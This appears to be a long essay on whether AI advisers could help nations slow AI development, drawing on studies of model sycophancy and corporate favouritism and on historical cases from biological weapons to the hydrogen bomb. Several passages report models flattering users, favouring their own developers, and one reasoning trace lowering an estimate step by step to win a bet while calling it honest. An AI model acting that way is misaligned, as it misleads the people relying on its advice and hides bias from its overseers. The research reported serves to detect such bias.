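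A 10% risk isn't enough on its own to decide whether to slow down. If safety research cut that risk by a tenth each year, a one-year delay would lower it by about one percentage point. That is roughly enough to justify the delay on Carlsmith's figures, but not on Bostrom's.

Kauk asked the models about the risk of AI, not whether its development should slow down. Kauk also used a single English wording and told the models nothing about the person asking, so the study can't show whether a campaigner and a chief executive would get different answers. A commenter on Wei Dai's proposal guessed that a future model would recommend slowing down because experts disagree so much about the danger.

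A sound test would ask many models directly whether AI development should slow, and repeat the question for people who say they want speed, who say they want restraint, and who give no opinion. It would need to allow answers such as "only if rivals slow down too". Jensen and colleagues recommend similar precautions for any question without a known right answer, such as asking it more than once, shuffling the answer options and checking whether those options leave out answers a model would otherwise give.

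### Telling clients what they want to hear

Sycophancy could make an AI adviser's answer depend on who is asking. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because the update had made it too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

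Sycophancy is hard to notice in advice about risk, because a reassuring report may be perfectly reasonable. Take again the official whose adviser is right nine times in ten, and who can lower her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 1.2% when it gives no warning. Now suppose the adviser has learned that she hopes to go ahead, and drops half of its warnings. Out of 1,000 situations, 910 now bring no warning, and 55 of those are dangerous. Her estimate should be about 6%, but if she doesn't know about the flattery she will still believe it is 1.2%. (The numbers are invented.)

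Her staff can't detect this from one conversation, but they could ask the same question once as supporters of the permit and once as opponents, and compare the estimated risks. The two reports might reasonably emphasise different points, but the estimates should be about the same.

### The developer's interests

A commenter on Dai's proposal shares Goldhaber's fear that developers will train away their models' concerns about AI. The commenter worries that this could heavily bias models against accurately assessing the risk of making AI more capable.

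The evidence so far concerns a milder bias, in which some models favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories, and measured how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about their own maker. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the maximum possible), xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper also found strong evidence of favouritism in models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none in those from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

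One of the more extreme answers came from a DeepSeek model. The researchers gave it an article about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, and added that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. That answer may be defensible, so the researchers needed thousands of comparisons to detect a bias.

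In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested models' forecasts about the AI industry. They asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. In another test, a user shared a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely such models were to lead to AGI at any company. The tagged company should have made no difference, but Claude models again favoured Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias in either test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

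Many of these biases were small, but a small bias can change a decision when the client is close to a threshold. In the earlier two-world example, an adviser that understated the probability of the high-risk world as 14% instead of 15% would reverse the decision. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help. In one of Betley's tests, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows a first estimate of 54 million, which the model lowered step by step to 36 million while repeatedly calling its answer honest. An estimate of the risk from a training run also depends on many uncertain assumptions, so a model could shift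 it in the same way.

A developer could make a model biased in its favour without intending to, simply by telling the model who made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever company matched the identity the researchers gave them. When told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred the invented company that had supposedly trained it.

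Some biases may help the whole AI industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models repeatedly put AI first when people asked what to study, where to invest or which career to choose. This is only indirect evidence of how models would advise on the pace of AI, because someone can recommend a career in AI and still want the technology to advance slowly.

### Choosing an adviser that agrees

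Even if nobody deliberately skews a model, clients can look for one that agrees with them. Suppose five models each have an independent 20% chance of recommending that the minister grant the permit. There is a 67% chance that at least one will recommend it, and the developer can attach that report to its application. Over time, cautious people and bold people may each keep using the advisers that agree with them, so both groups would have professional-looking analyses that supported their views.

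Two rival governments would probably each prefer models built at home, but they might get similar estimates of the risk. Kauk found that Chinese models gave only slightly higher estimates than American ones, a difference that would turn 10% into about 12%. Recommendations may vary more, since the models that chose nuclear options most and least often in the nuclear benchmark were both Chinese, and the first chose them almost three times as often as the second.

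Governments that use the same model would not necessarily get the same advice either. In both benchmarks by Jensen and colleagues, recommendations depended on the country the model was advising. This isn't necessarily a fault, because countries in different positions may need different strategies. But sharing a model won't slow the race if it advises one government to wait and its rival to go ahead.

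### Duties, rules and tests

Goldhaber wants advisers to have a fiduciary attitude, which means serving the interests users would endorse on reflection, even when they would enjoy flattery more. In a later essay he compares this to the duty of a doctor, who puts a patient's health above the patient's wishes and also has obligations to public health. Those wider obligations matter because, in a prisoner's dilemma, an adviser loyal only to its client will recommend racing, which is the client's best choice whatever the rival does. A duty to the client would protect a minister from flattery but would not by itself lead to restraint.

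Outsiders can hold a developer to its published rules of conduct. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by leaving out relevant facts. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help users. Finke and Casper nevertheless found favouritism in both companies' models. They found none in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, although they could find no public statement from these companies about conflicts of interest. With only seven companies, this pattern could be chance, but the results for OpenAI and Anthropic show that a written rule is not enough to prevent favouritism.

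Independent tests can check whether a model follows the rules. Anthropic's own reports on recent Claude models describe the models' honesty as high overall, but Betley and colleagues found violations by the same models in most of their tests. The researchers looked for bias by changing one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the name of a company. A government could do the same by changing the applicant's name on a permit application to that of the adviser's own developer. Sometimes an instruction to be fair is enough to remove the bias. When coding assistants graded answers from other models, this worked for Anthropic's assistant but not for OpenAI's.

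Testing an adviser by swapping company names would miss a bias that favours every AI developer equally. If training had made the adviser understate the danger of all large training runs, its estimate of the danger would stay the same whichever company applied, and it would pass. Testers could instead describe an equally uncertain danger from another technology, such as an experiment with viruses, and see whether the adviser recommends more caution. They would first have to decide which dangers are comparable, and the developers would probably dispute their choice.

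## When expert analysis led to restraint

Accurate, unbiased advice can still change nothing, but people have several times held back a promising technology because experts advised them to. The four cases here all ended in some restraint, so they can show what made it possible but not how often it happens. Expert advice did not prevent the United States from building the hydrogen bomb, for example, though its senior nuclear advisers had recommended against it.

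### Biological weapons

In 1969 the United States had stocks of biological weapons, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax. The Vietnam War was under way, and public criticism was growing. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected more criticism, so he asked for a policy review in April, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in May.

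Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave Kissinger, a former colleague, studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use. A panel of the president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks.

In October the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, summarised the arguments. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. The weapons were also poorly suited to retaliation, because it would take a long time to detect an attack, respond and infect the enemy's population. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

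They were much less certain about what other countries were doing. They admitted that intelligence was very limited and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". But the recommendation didn't depend on knowing what rivals had. If the weapons were useless for deterrence or retaliation, the United States would lose little by giving them up, even if a rival kept its own.

The staff set out four options: a full arsenal, weapons that only incapacitate people, research into both attack and defence, and research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces) supported the last option. It would also save money, because biological agents decay and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops, cost $800,000 a year.

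On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare and limit its programme to defensive research (National Security Council, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, 1969). He said he wanted policies based on facts rather than fears of what the facts might be. He also expected the decision to make him popular. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

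The same review led to a very different result for chemical weapons. The agencies generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones, and supporters of the American stockpile argued that the threat of chemical retaliation would deter an attack. Nixon promised not to use chemical weapons first but kept them for retaliation. His promise didn't cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. So the government gave up only the weapons it considered useless.

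Nixon's officials thought the United States would do better without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it needed no agreement before giving them up. Its position therefore differed from the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which both assume that a country does better by arming if its rival arms. The American decision to limit research to defence made an agreement easier, because it was the only option that allowed the United States to support a treaty Britain had drafted. In 1972 many countries, including the Soviet Union, signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system of inspections.

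### The Soviet programme

At about the time Nixon gave up biological weapons, Soviet leaders decided to develop more advanced ones. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates their decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants that worked on the weapons under civilian cover.

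Expert advice helped start this programme too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union. He knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he probably concluded that the quickest way to get money for it was to promise new weapons. In a memorandum from 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly told the party leadership that using modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons was vital to national defence. Several scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research.

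Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought, as the Americans did, that biological weapons were ineffective and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, disagreed. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably won the argument by claiming that the Americans had only pretended to end their programme and had moved the research to companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped to secure money for weapons projects, and the Politburo rarely challenged the military. One of the six conditions for good advice to lead to a slowdown is that the analysis reaches decision-makers undistorted, and this did not happen in Moscow.

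This account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork. The official documents remain secret, and the scientists who later talked about the programme had not taken part in the highest-level decisions.

The Americans had tried to show that they were serious. They let journalists watch the weapons being destroyed, and in August 1972 they showed a Soviet delegation around former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory security briefings, officials told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons.

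Some American actions made this easier to believe. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a covert campaign in the late 1960s to make the Soviet Union think the Americans had a secret biological programme. The CIA also disobeyed Nixon's order and kept a small stock that included 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee exposed the stock in 1975. That was too late to explain the original Soviet decision, but it may have strengthened Soviet suspicions.

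Nixon's order also allowed research into offensive uses where it was needed to plan a defence. An outsider would find it hard to tell such research from work on a weapon. An AI developer that pauses capabilities work but continues safety research creates a similar difficulty, especially if it decides for itself which research counts as safety.

The other parties took years to learn what the Soviet Union was doing. American intelligence on the programme was meagre and often unreliable in the 1970s. A State Department paper (2020) quotes a 1984 American report accusing the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme, but its full scale emerged only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later Russian officials have denied it. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add monitoring to the convention, partly because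 it doubted that monitoring could detect cheating. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a later American finding that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to comply with the convention.

Soviet cheating did not lead the United States to restart its programme. It had stopped because it thought the weapons had little military value, and a rival's decision to build them did not make them more useful. But even a sound analysis can become outdated while the policy based on it continues. The American analysis of 1969 could not take full account of genetic engineering, which Soviet scientists later used to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet military may have wanted such weapons to kill the survivors of a nuclear war. The American staff had considered an attack of this kind and called it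 "a credible but tenuous threat".

### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering also worried the scientists who were inventing it in the United States. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, and they can copy it by putting it into bacteria. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to modify *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, by inserting DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

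In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues had no evidence that these experiments had harmed anyone, and they said their concern was based on potential risk.

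Scientists generally observed the moratorium, although no law required it. The request covered only some experiments, came from leaders in the field, and set no precedent for a permanent ban. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next, so researchers could expect an answer within months. Most had other work to do in the meantime, and they wouldn't fall behind if their competitors waited too.

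About 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants wanted a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous microbes, to wait until better precautions existed.

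The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976. It could withdraw money from a university that broke them, but private companies followed them voluntarily. The agency began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

The strict pause therefore lasted about seven months. The scientists who called for it wanted time to work out suitable precautions, so its short length doesn't make it a failure. But Carlsmith warned supporters of restraint that learning more might shift the balance towards going ahead, and this case resembles that. The participants at Asilomar also had an interest in the outcome, since most of them hoped to do the research. They kept biological weapons and the wider social effects of genetic engineering largely off the agenda.

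A small laboratory can do these experiments, so nobody could have been sure that every country was complying. Soviet scientists took part in the conference's discussions while their government was already building a secret weapons programme around the same methods. The moratorium worked among scientists who published their results and wanted one another's respect, but it did not restrain people who worked in secret.

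### The ozone layer

The case of the ozone layer involved far more money. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They were popular because they don't burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs would drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light:

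- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction removes an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed the ozone loss they predicted. Laboratory measurements soon supported the chemistry, but governments would have had to wait a long time for agreement on how large the loss would be. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised its estimate to more than 16% in 1979 and lowered it to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

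The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The ban was fairly easy to comply with because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. Refrigerators were harder to redesign. The chemical industry attacked the theory and lobbied against further limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes when the pressure for regulation eased in the early 1980s.

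In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of its stations had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted a loss this large. The discovery alarmed the public but didn't prove that CFCs were responsible, and scientists were still collecting the decisive evidence when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence grew stronger, and wealthy countries stopped almost all production by 1996.

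Industry's position had changed by then. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company that switched alone would have had to sell a more expensive product than its competitors. An international limit removed that disadvantage, and a large company with a strong research department could even expect to gain. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to give them up.

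The treaty also gave countries strong reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 wealthier countries helped them pay for the change. Every country eventually ratified the treaty. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth many times its cost to the United States even if it acted alone, because of the skin cancer and other harm from ozone loss that the cuts would prevent.

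Inspectors can detect large-scale cheating without entering a factory, because the gases mix into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The ozone layer is recovering, although the Antarctic hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

### Mirror bacteria

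Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Many molecules in living things can have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Some biologists wanted to make one, partly to learn how life works and partly because mirror molecules could be used in long-lasting drugs.

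In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and they break bacterial proteins into pieces to prepare a further attack. Mirror proteins would probably resist both recognition and breakdown, so mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not kill mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment with little to stop them.

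The authors published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning. They could test parts of the argument on individual mirror molecules, but they couldn't test all of it without making a mirror organism. They thought making one was at least a decade away and would take major investment. They were confident enough to recommend that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for it.

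The warning is unusually persuasive because some of its authors had wanted to do the research themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project after she studied the risks. The other authors included experts in immunology, ecology and plant disease, who could judge dangers that the people trying to build a cell might have missed.

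Scientists continued the discussion in 2025 at meetings in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Scientists disagree mainly about where to stop. Chemists can already make mirror proteins without a living cell, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to end that work. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs and would also bring researchers much closer to making a mirror bacterium. Some researchers think the danger is so distant that limits on these earlier steps would do more harm than good.

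Restraint has been easy so far because no company sells mirror bacteria, no army depends on them, and scientists can pursue most of the medical benefits another way. It also hasn't been seriously tested. Funders can refuse a grant application that openly proposes to build a mirror cell, but a laboratory with its own money could begin with steps that look like ordinary chemistry.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

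| Case | Cost of restraint | Did rivals join? | Could outsiders check? | How long has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very low for the United States | The Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it | Hardly at all | In the United States, since 1969, apart from the CIA's small stock |
| Recombinant DNA | Months of delay | Yes, among scientists who worked openly | Partly, through funding and publications | About seven months, followed by rules that grew looser |
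| CFCs | Substantial, but much less than the benefits | Yes, eventually every country | Yes, by measuring the air | Since 1987, with some cheating |
| Mirror bacteria | Low so far | Scientists in several countries support it | Partly, through funding | Only since December 2024 |

In all four cases, the people who held back gave up little compared with what they expected to gain. For advanced AI, this is true only of short pauses. Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue in one quarter from models less than six months old, while DuPont earned about 2% from CFCs. A long delay would cost an AI developer much more of its business, unless its competitors also waited.

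Substitutes made restraint easier. The United States still had nuclear weapons after it gave up biological ones, and manufacturers found other gases to replace CFCs. Biologists could return to most of their experiments once they had safer laboratories and weaker bacteria. AI developers have a partial substitute, because they can keep improving products built on existing models, and specialised systems might provide some of the hoped-for medical benefits. But an older model is not a substitute if a government believes that whoever has the most capable general system will lead the world.

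In each case, a small group of people could do much to bring about restraint. The leading genetic engineers fitted into one conference centre, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. This is partly true of AI, since only a few companies can train the most capable models, and the heads of several of them agreed in 2026 that the pace was too fast. But these companies compete far more directly than the biologists at Asilomar did, and some of their strongest competitors are in China. AI experts also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The biologists were uncertain about the danger too, but a pause of a few months needed much less agreement than a delay of years would.

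None of the four cases required a country to accept a large military loss. Restraint on advanced AI probably would, because AI can already find and exploit flaws in computer systems and may soon speed up the development of other weapons. American and Chinese leaders both treat it as important to national power. Better analysis might persuade them that some uses of AI are as unreliable in war as biological weapons seemed in 1969, and they could then give up those uses without waiting for each other. They would be much less likely to give up a system that they expected to work, just as the United States kept its nerve gas when it destroyed its anthrax in the early 1970s.

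## When expert analysis was overruled or fed a race

Expert analysis has also helped start arms races, and leaders have rejected advice to stay out of them. Both happened in the United States between 1939 and 1961, with the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles. In AI, people who were worried about the technology founded two of the companies now competing to build it.

### The German bomb

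Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Einstein asked the government to speed up research and secure a supply of uranium, and pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

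In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) treats the American atomic bomb programme as a case where expert advice sped up a race with no competitor. In June 1942 Germany decided against a large bomb programme. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The American programme later used 0.4% of the country's economic output in its peak year. Belfield thinks that without the scientists' advocacy, nuclear weapons might have arrived up to a decade later.

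That is speculative, and the letter didn't launch the programme by itself. Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. But Einstein came to regret his part. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a 1947 issue of Newsweek in which he said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

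No analyst could have told him this in 1939, because Germany hadn't yet made its decision. An excellent adviser might have put the chance of a German bomb at only 10% and still recommended an American one, because of what Hitler could have done with a monopoly. Belfield agrees that the scientists' choice was defensible given what they knew.

Better information arrived later in the bomb project but changed almost nothing. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and he left the project. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the bomb before Germany's defeat. By then the project had acquired other purposes. Three weeks after Germany surrendered, a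 committee advising on atomic policy generally agreed that the United States should work as fast as possible to stay ahead, while trying to improve relations with the Soviet Union.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. In November the Gaither report, by a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Eisenhower doubted the more alarming claims and accepted only some of the panel's recommendations, but the idea of a "missile gap" spread.

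Intelligence estimates from 1958 seemed to confirm it. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later recalled their predictions, which Belfield sets against what the United States learned in 1961:

| | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force and CIA estimate for 1959, if the Soviets made a crash effort | Perhaps several hundred |
| Their estimate for 1960–61 | Almost certainly several hundred |
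| Their estimate for later in the 1960s | Thousands |
| Ellsberg's account of what the United States found in 1961 | Four |

By then the United States had about 40 missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg saw that the small number of Soviet missiles also undermined the analysts' picture of Soviet aims, because a country planning a surprise attack would have built many missiles while it could, and the Soviet Union had chosen not to.

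The people who got this wrong were able and hard-working. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND and was so convinced of the danger that he didn't join the pension plan. He later blamed the mistake on his access to secret intelligence, which gave him and his colleagues confidence in estimates that outsiders couldn't challenge. The Army and Navy doubted the missile gap, but they had little influence. An AI adviser that relied on the same estimates, and on Khrushchev's speeches, could easily have made the same mistake. Better evidence, especially satellite photographs, settled the question, rather than better reasoning about the old evidence.

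The missile gap therefore gives the strongest reason to think that accurate information would have calmed a race, though learning the truth did little to calm this one. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, so it built the great majority of them after learning that it was ahead. Officials had committed to some of these missiles before they learned this, and the new estimate was so secret that the public could go on believing in the gap.

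In October 1961 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed in a speech that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Belfield suggests that Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that the speech may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. He also links it to the largest nuclear test in history, which followed nine days later, though Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. Accurate information about who is ahead can alarm the country that is behind, even if it reassures the country in front.

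Analysts sometimes underestimate their rivals' capabilities as well as overestimate them. Belfield lists an imaginary "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s as another false alarm, but he also notes that American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took only four. He chose his cases as warnings and doesn't claim that they show which mistake is more common.

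### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

That first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started an argument about a much larger weapon. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, and its size had no natural limit.

The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez went to Washington in October to campaign for the Super. Galison and Bernstein show that their evidence about the Soviet Union was weak. Lawrence and Alvarez told a senator that the Soviets had a leading expert on light elements and would have trouble matching America's stock of ordinary atomic bombs, so they had every reason to try to get the Super first. John Manley, the associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, admitted that the Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet progress. He concluded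 that they should stop guessing at Soviet timetables and work as fast as their resources allowed.

The General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met under J. Robert Oppenheimer at the end of October 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Each bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it only against military targets.

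Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They argued that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage, and that American work on the Super wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building its own. If the Soviets used one, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in retaliation as a Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

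The committee also recommended studying how to make more nuclear material and called for more work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not asking for general disarmament. Its members thought the country already had an adequate substitute for the Super, just as Nixon's officials later thought it had one for biological weapons when they gave those up.

In November the Atomic Energy Commission sent President Truman its own memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Its five members accepted the same technical premises, including that the Super would probably work, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time, and that by 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy. But they split three to two on what to do. Military leaders then added their view.

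| Who | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six members of the advisory committee | Never build it | Too dangerous to humanity, and atomic bombs are enough to retaliate |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite others to do the same | Wrong in itself, and a test by a cheat could probably be detected |
| Three of the five commissioners | Do not build it now | It would damage efforts for peace without making the country stronger |
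| The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss | Approach the Soviet Union secretly, and build it if that fails | Renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly |
| The heads of the armed forces | Find out whether it is feasible | A Soviet monopoly would be intolerable |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) acknowledged moral objections but said that military considerations "decisively outweigh" them. They also argued that American restraint would not stop others from developing the weapon. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss added that a government of atheists was unlikely to be moved by moral arguments, and that a Soviet project might already be well advanced.

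Strauss also corrected the commission's warning that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. He wrote that newer studies put the number at many hundreds. This better technical analysis removed one argument for restraint by making the weapon look less dangerous than its opponents had feared.

Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. According to Oxford University Press, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had sent him the Joint Chiefs' advice directly, bypassing the other two members of the special committee Truman had appointed to consider the bomb. When all three came to see him, the meeting lasted seven minutes because he had already made up his mind. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor, and that work would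 continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that on 31 January Truman also ordered a full review of American strategy, which was to consider the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. So he approved work on an American one before he had the analysis that might have helped him judge how much he needed it.

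### Whether better facts would have changed the decision

The commissioners agreed about the bomb's power, its chances of working and the Soviet Union's ability to build one. They disagreed about whether a bigger bomb would deter an attack, whether renouncing it would signal good faith or weakness, and how much it mattered that the weapon would kill civilians on a huge scale. This makes it hard to blame the decision on a mistake like the missile gap.

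The news that set off the argument didn't lead scientists to a single conclusion, either. Galison and Bernstein describe how Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, supported work on the Super until early September 1949 and turned against it after the Soviet test. Lawrence, who had paid the Super little attention, became one of its keenest advocates after the same test. As late as 21 October, Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Nine days later he signed the recommendation that it should never be produced.

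Better intelligence might even have strengthened the case for building the hydrogen bomb. Over lunch during the committee's meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would build one if the United States did, but not otherwise. But Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948. An adviser that discovered this would have cast doubt on Oppenheimer's prediction and supported Strauss's suspicion. The majority might still have recommended against building it, because they had argued that atomic bombs would be enough even if the Soviets went ahead.

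Better evidence could have helped on other points, such as Lawrence and Alvarez's fear that the Soviets were ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device first, in 1952. A more careful study of retaliation might also have shown whether hydrogen bombs would add anything to a large stock of atomic bombs. Truman would still have had to decide how much risk to accept for an agreement that the Soviet Union might refuse or break.

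### Companies founded on a warning

In the nuclear cases, scientists who feared a weapon helped to build it because they feared a rival more. Sam Altman reasoned similarly about AI in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in a lawsuit. He had considered whether people could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

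They and others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its announcement, OpenAI said that human-level AI could do great good, but also great damage if built or used incorrectly. In its 2018 charter, it worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a project that shared its values came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But in the same charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affected society.

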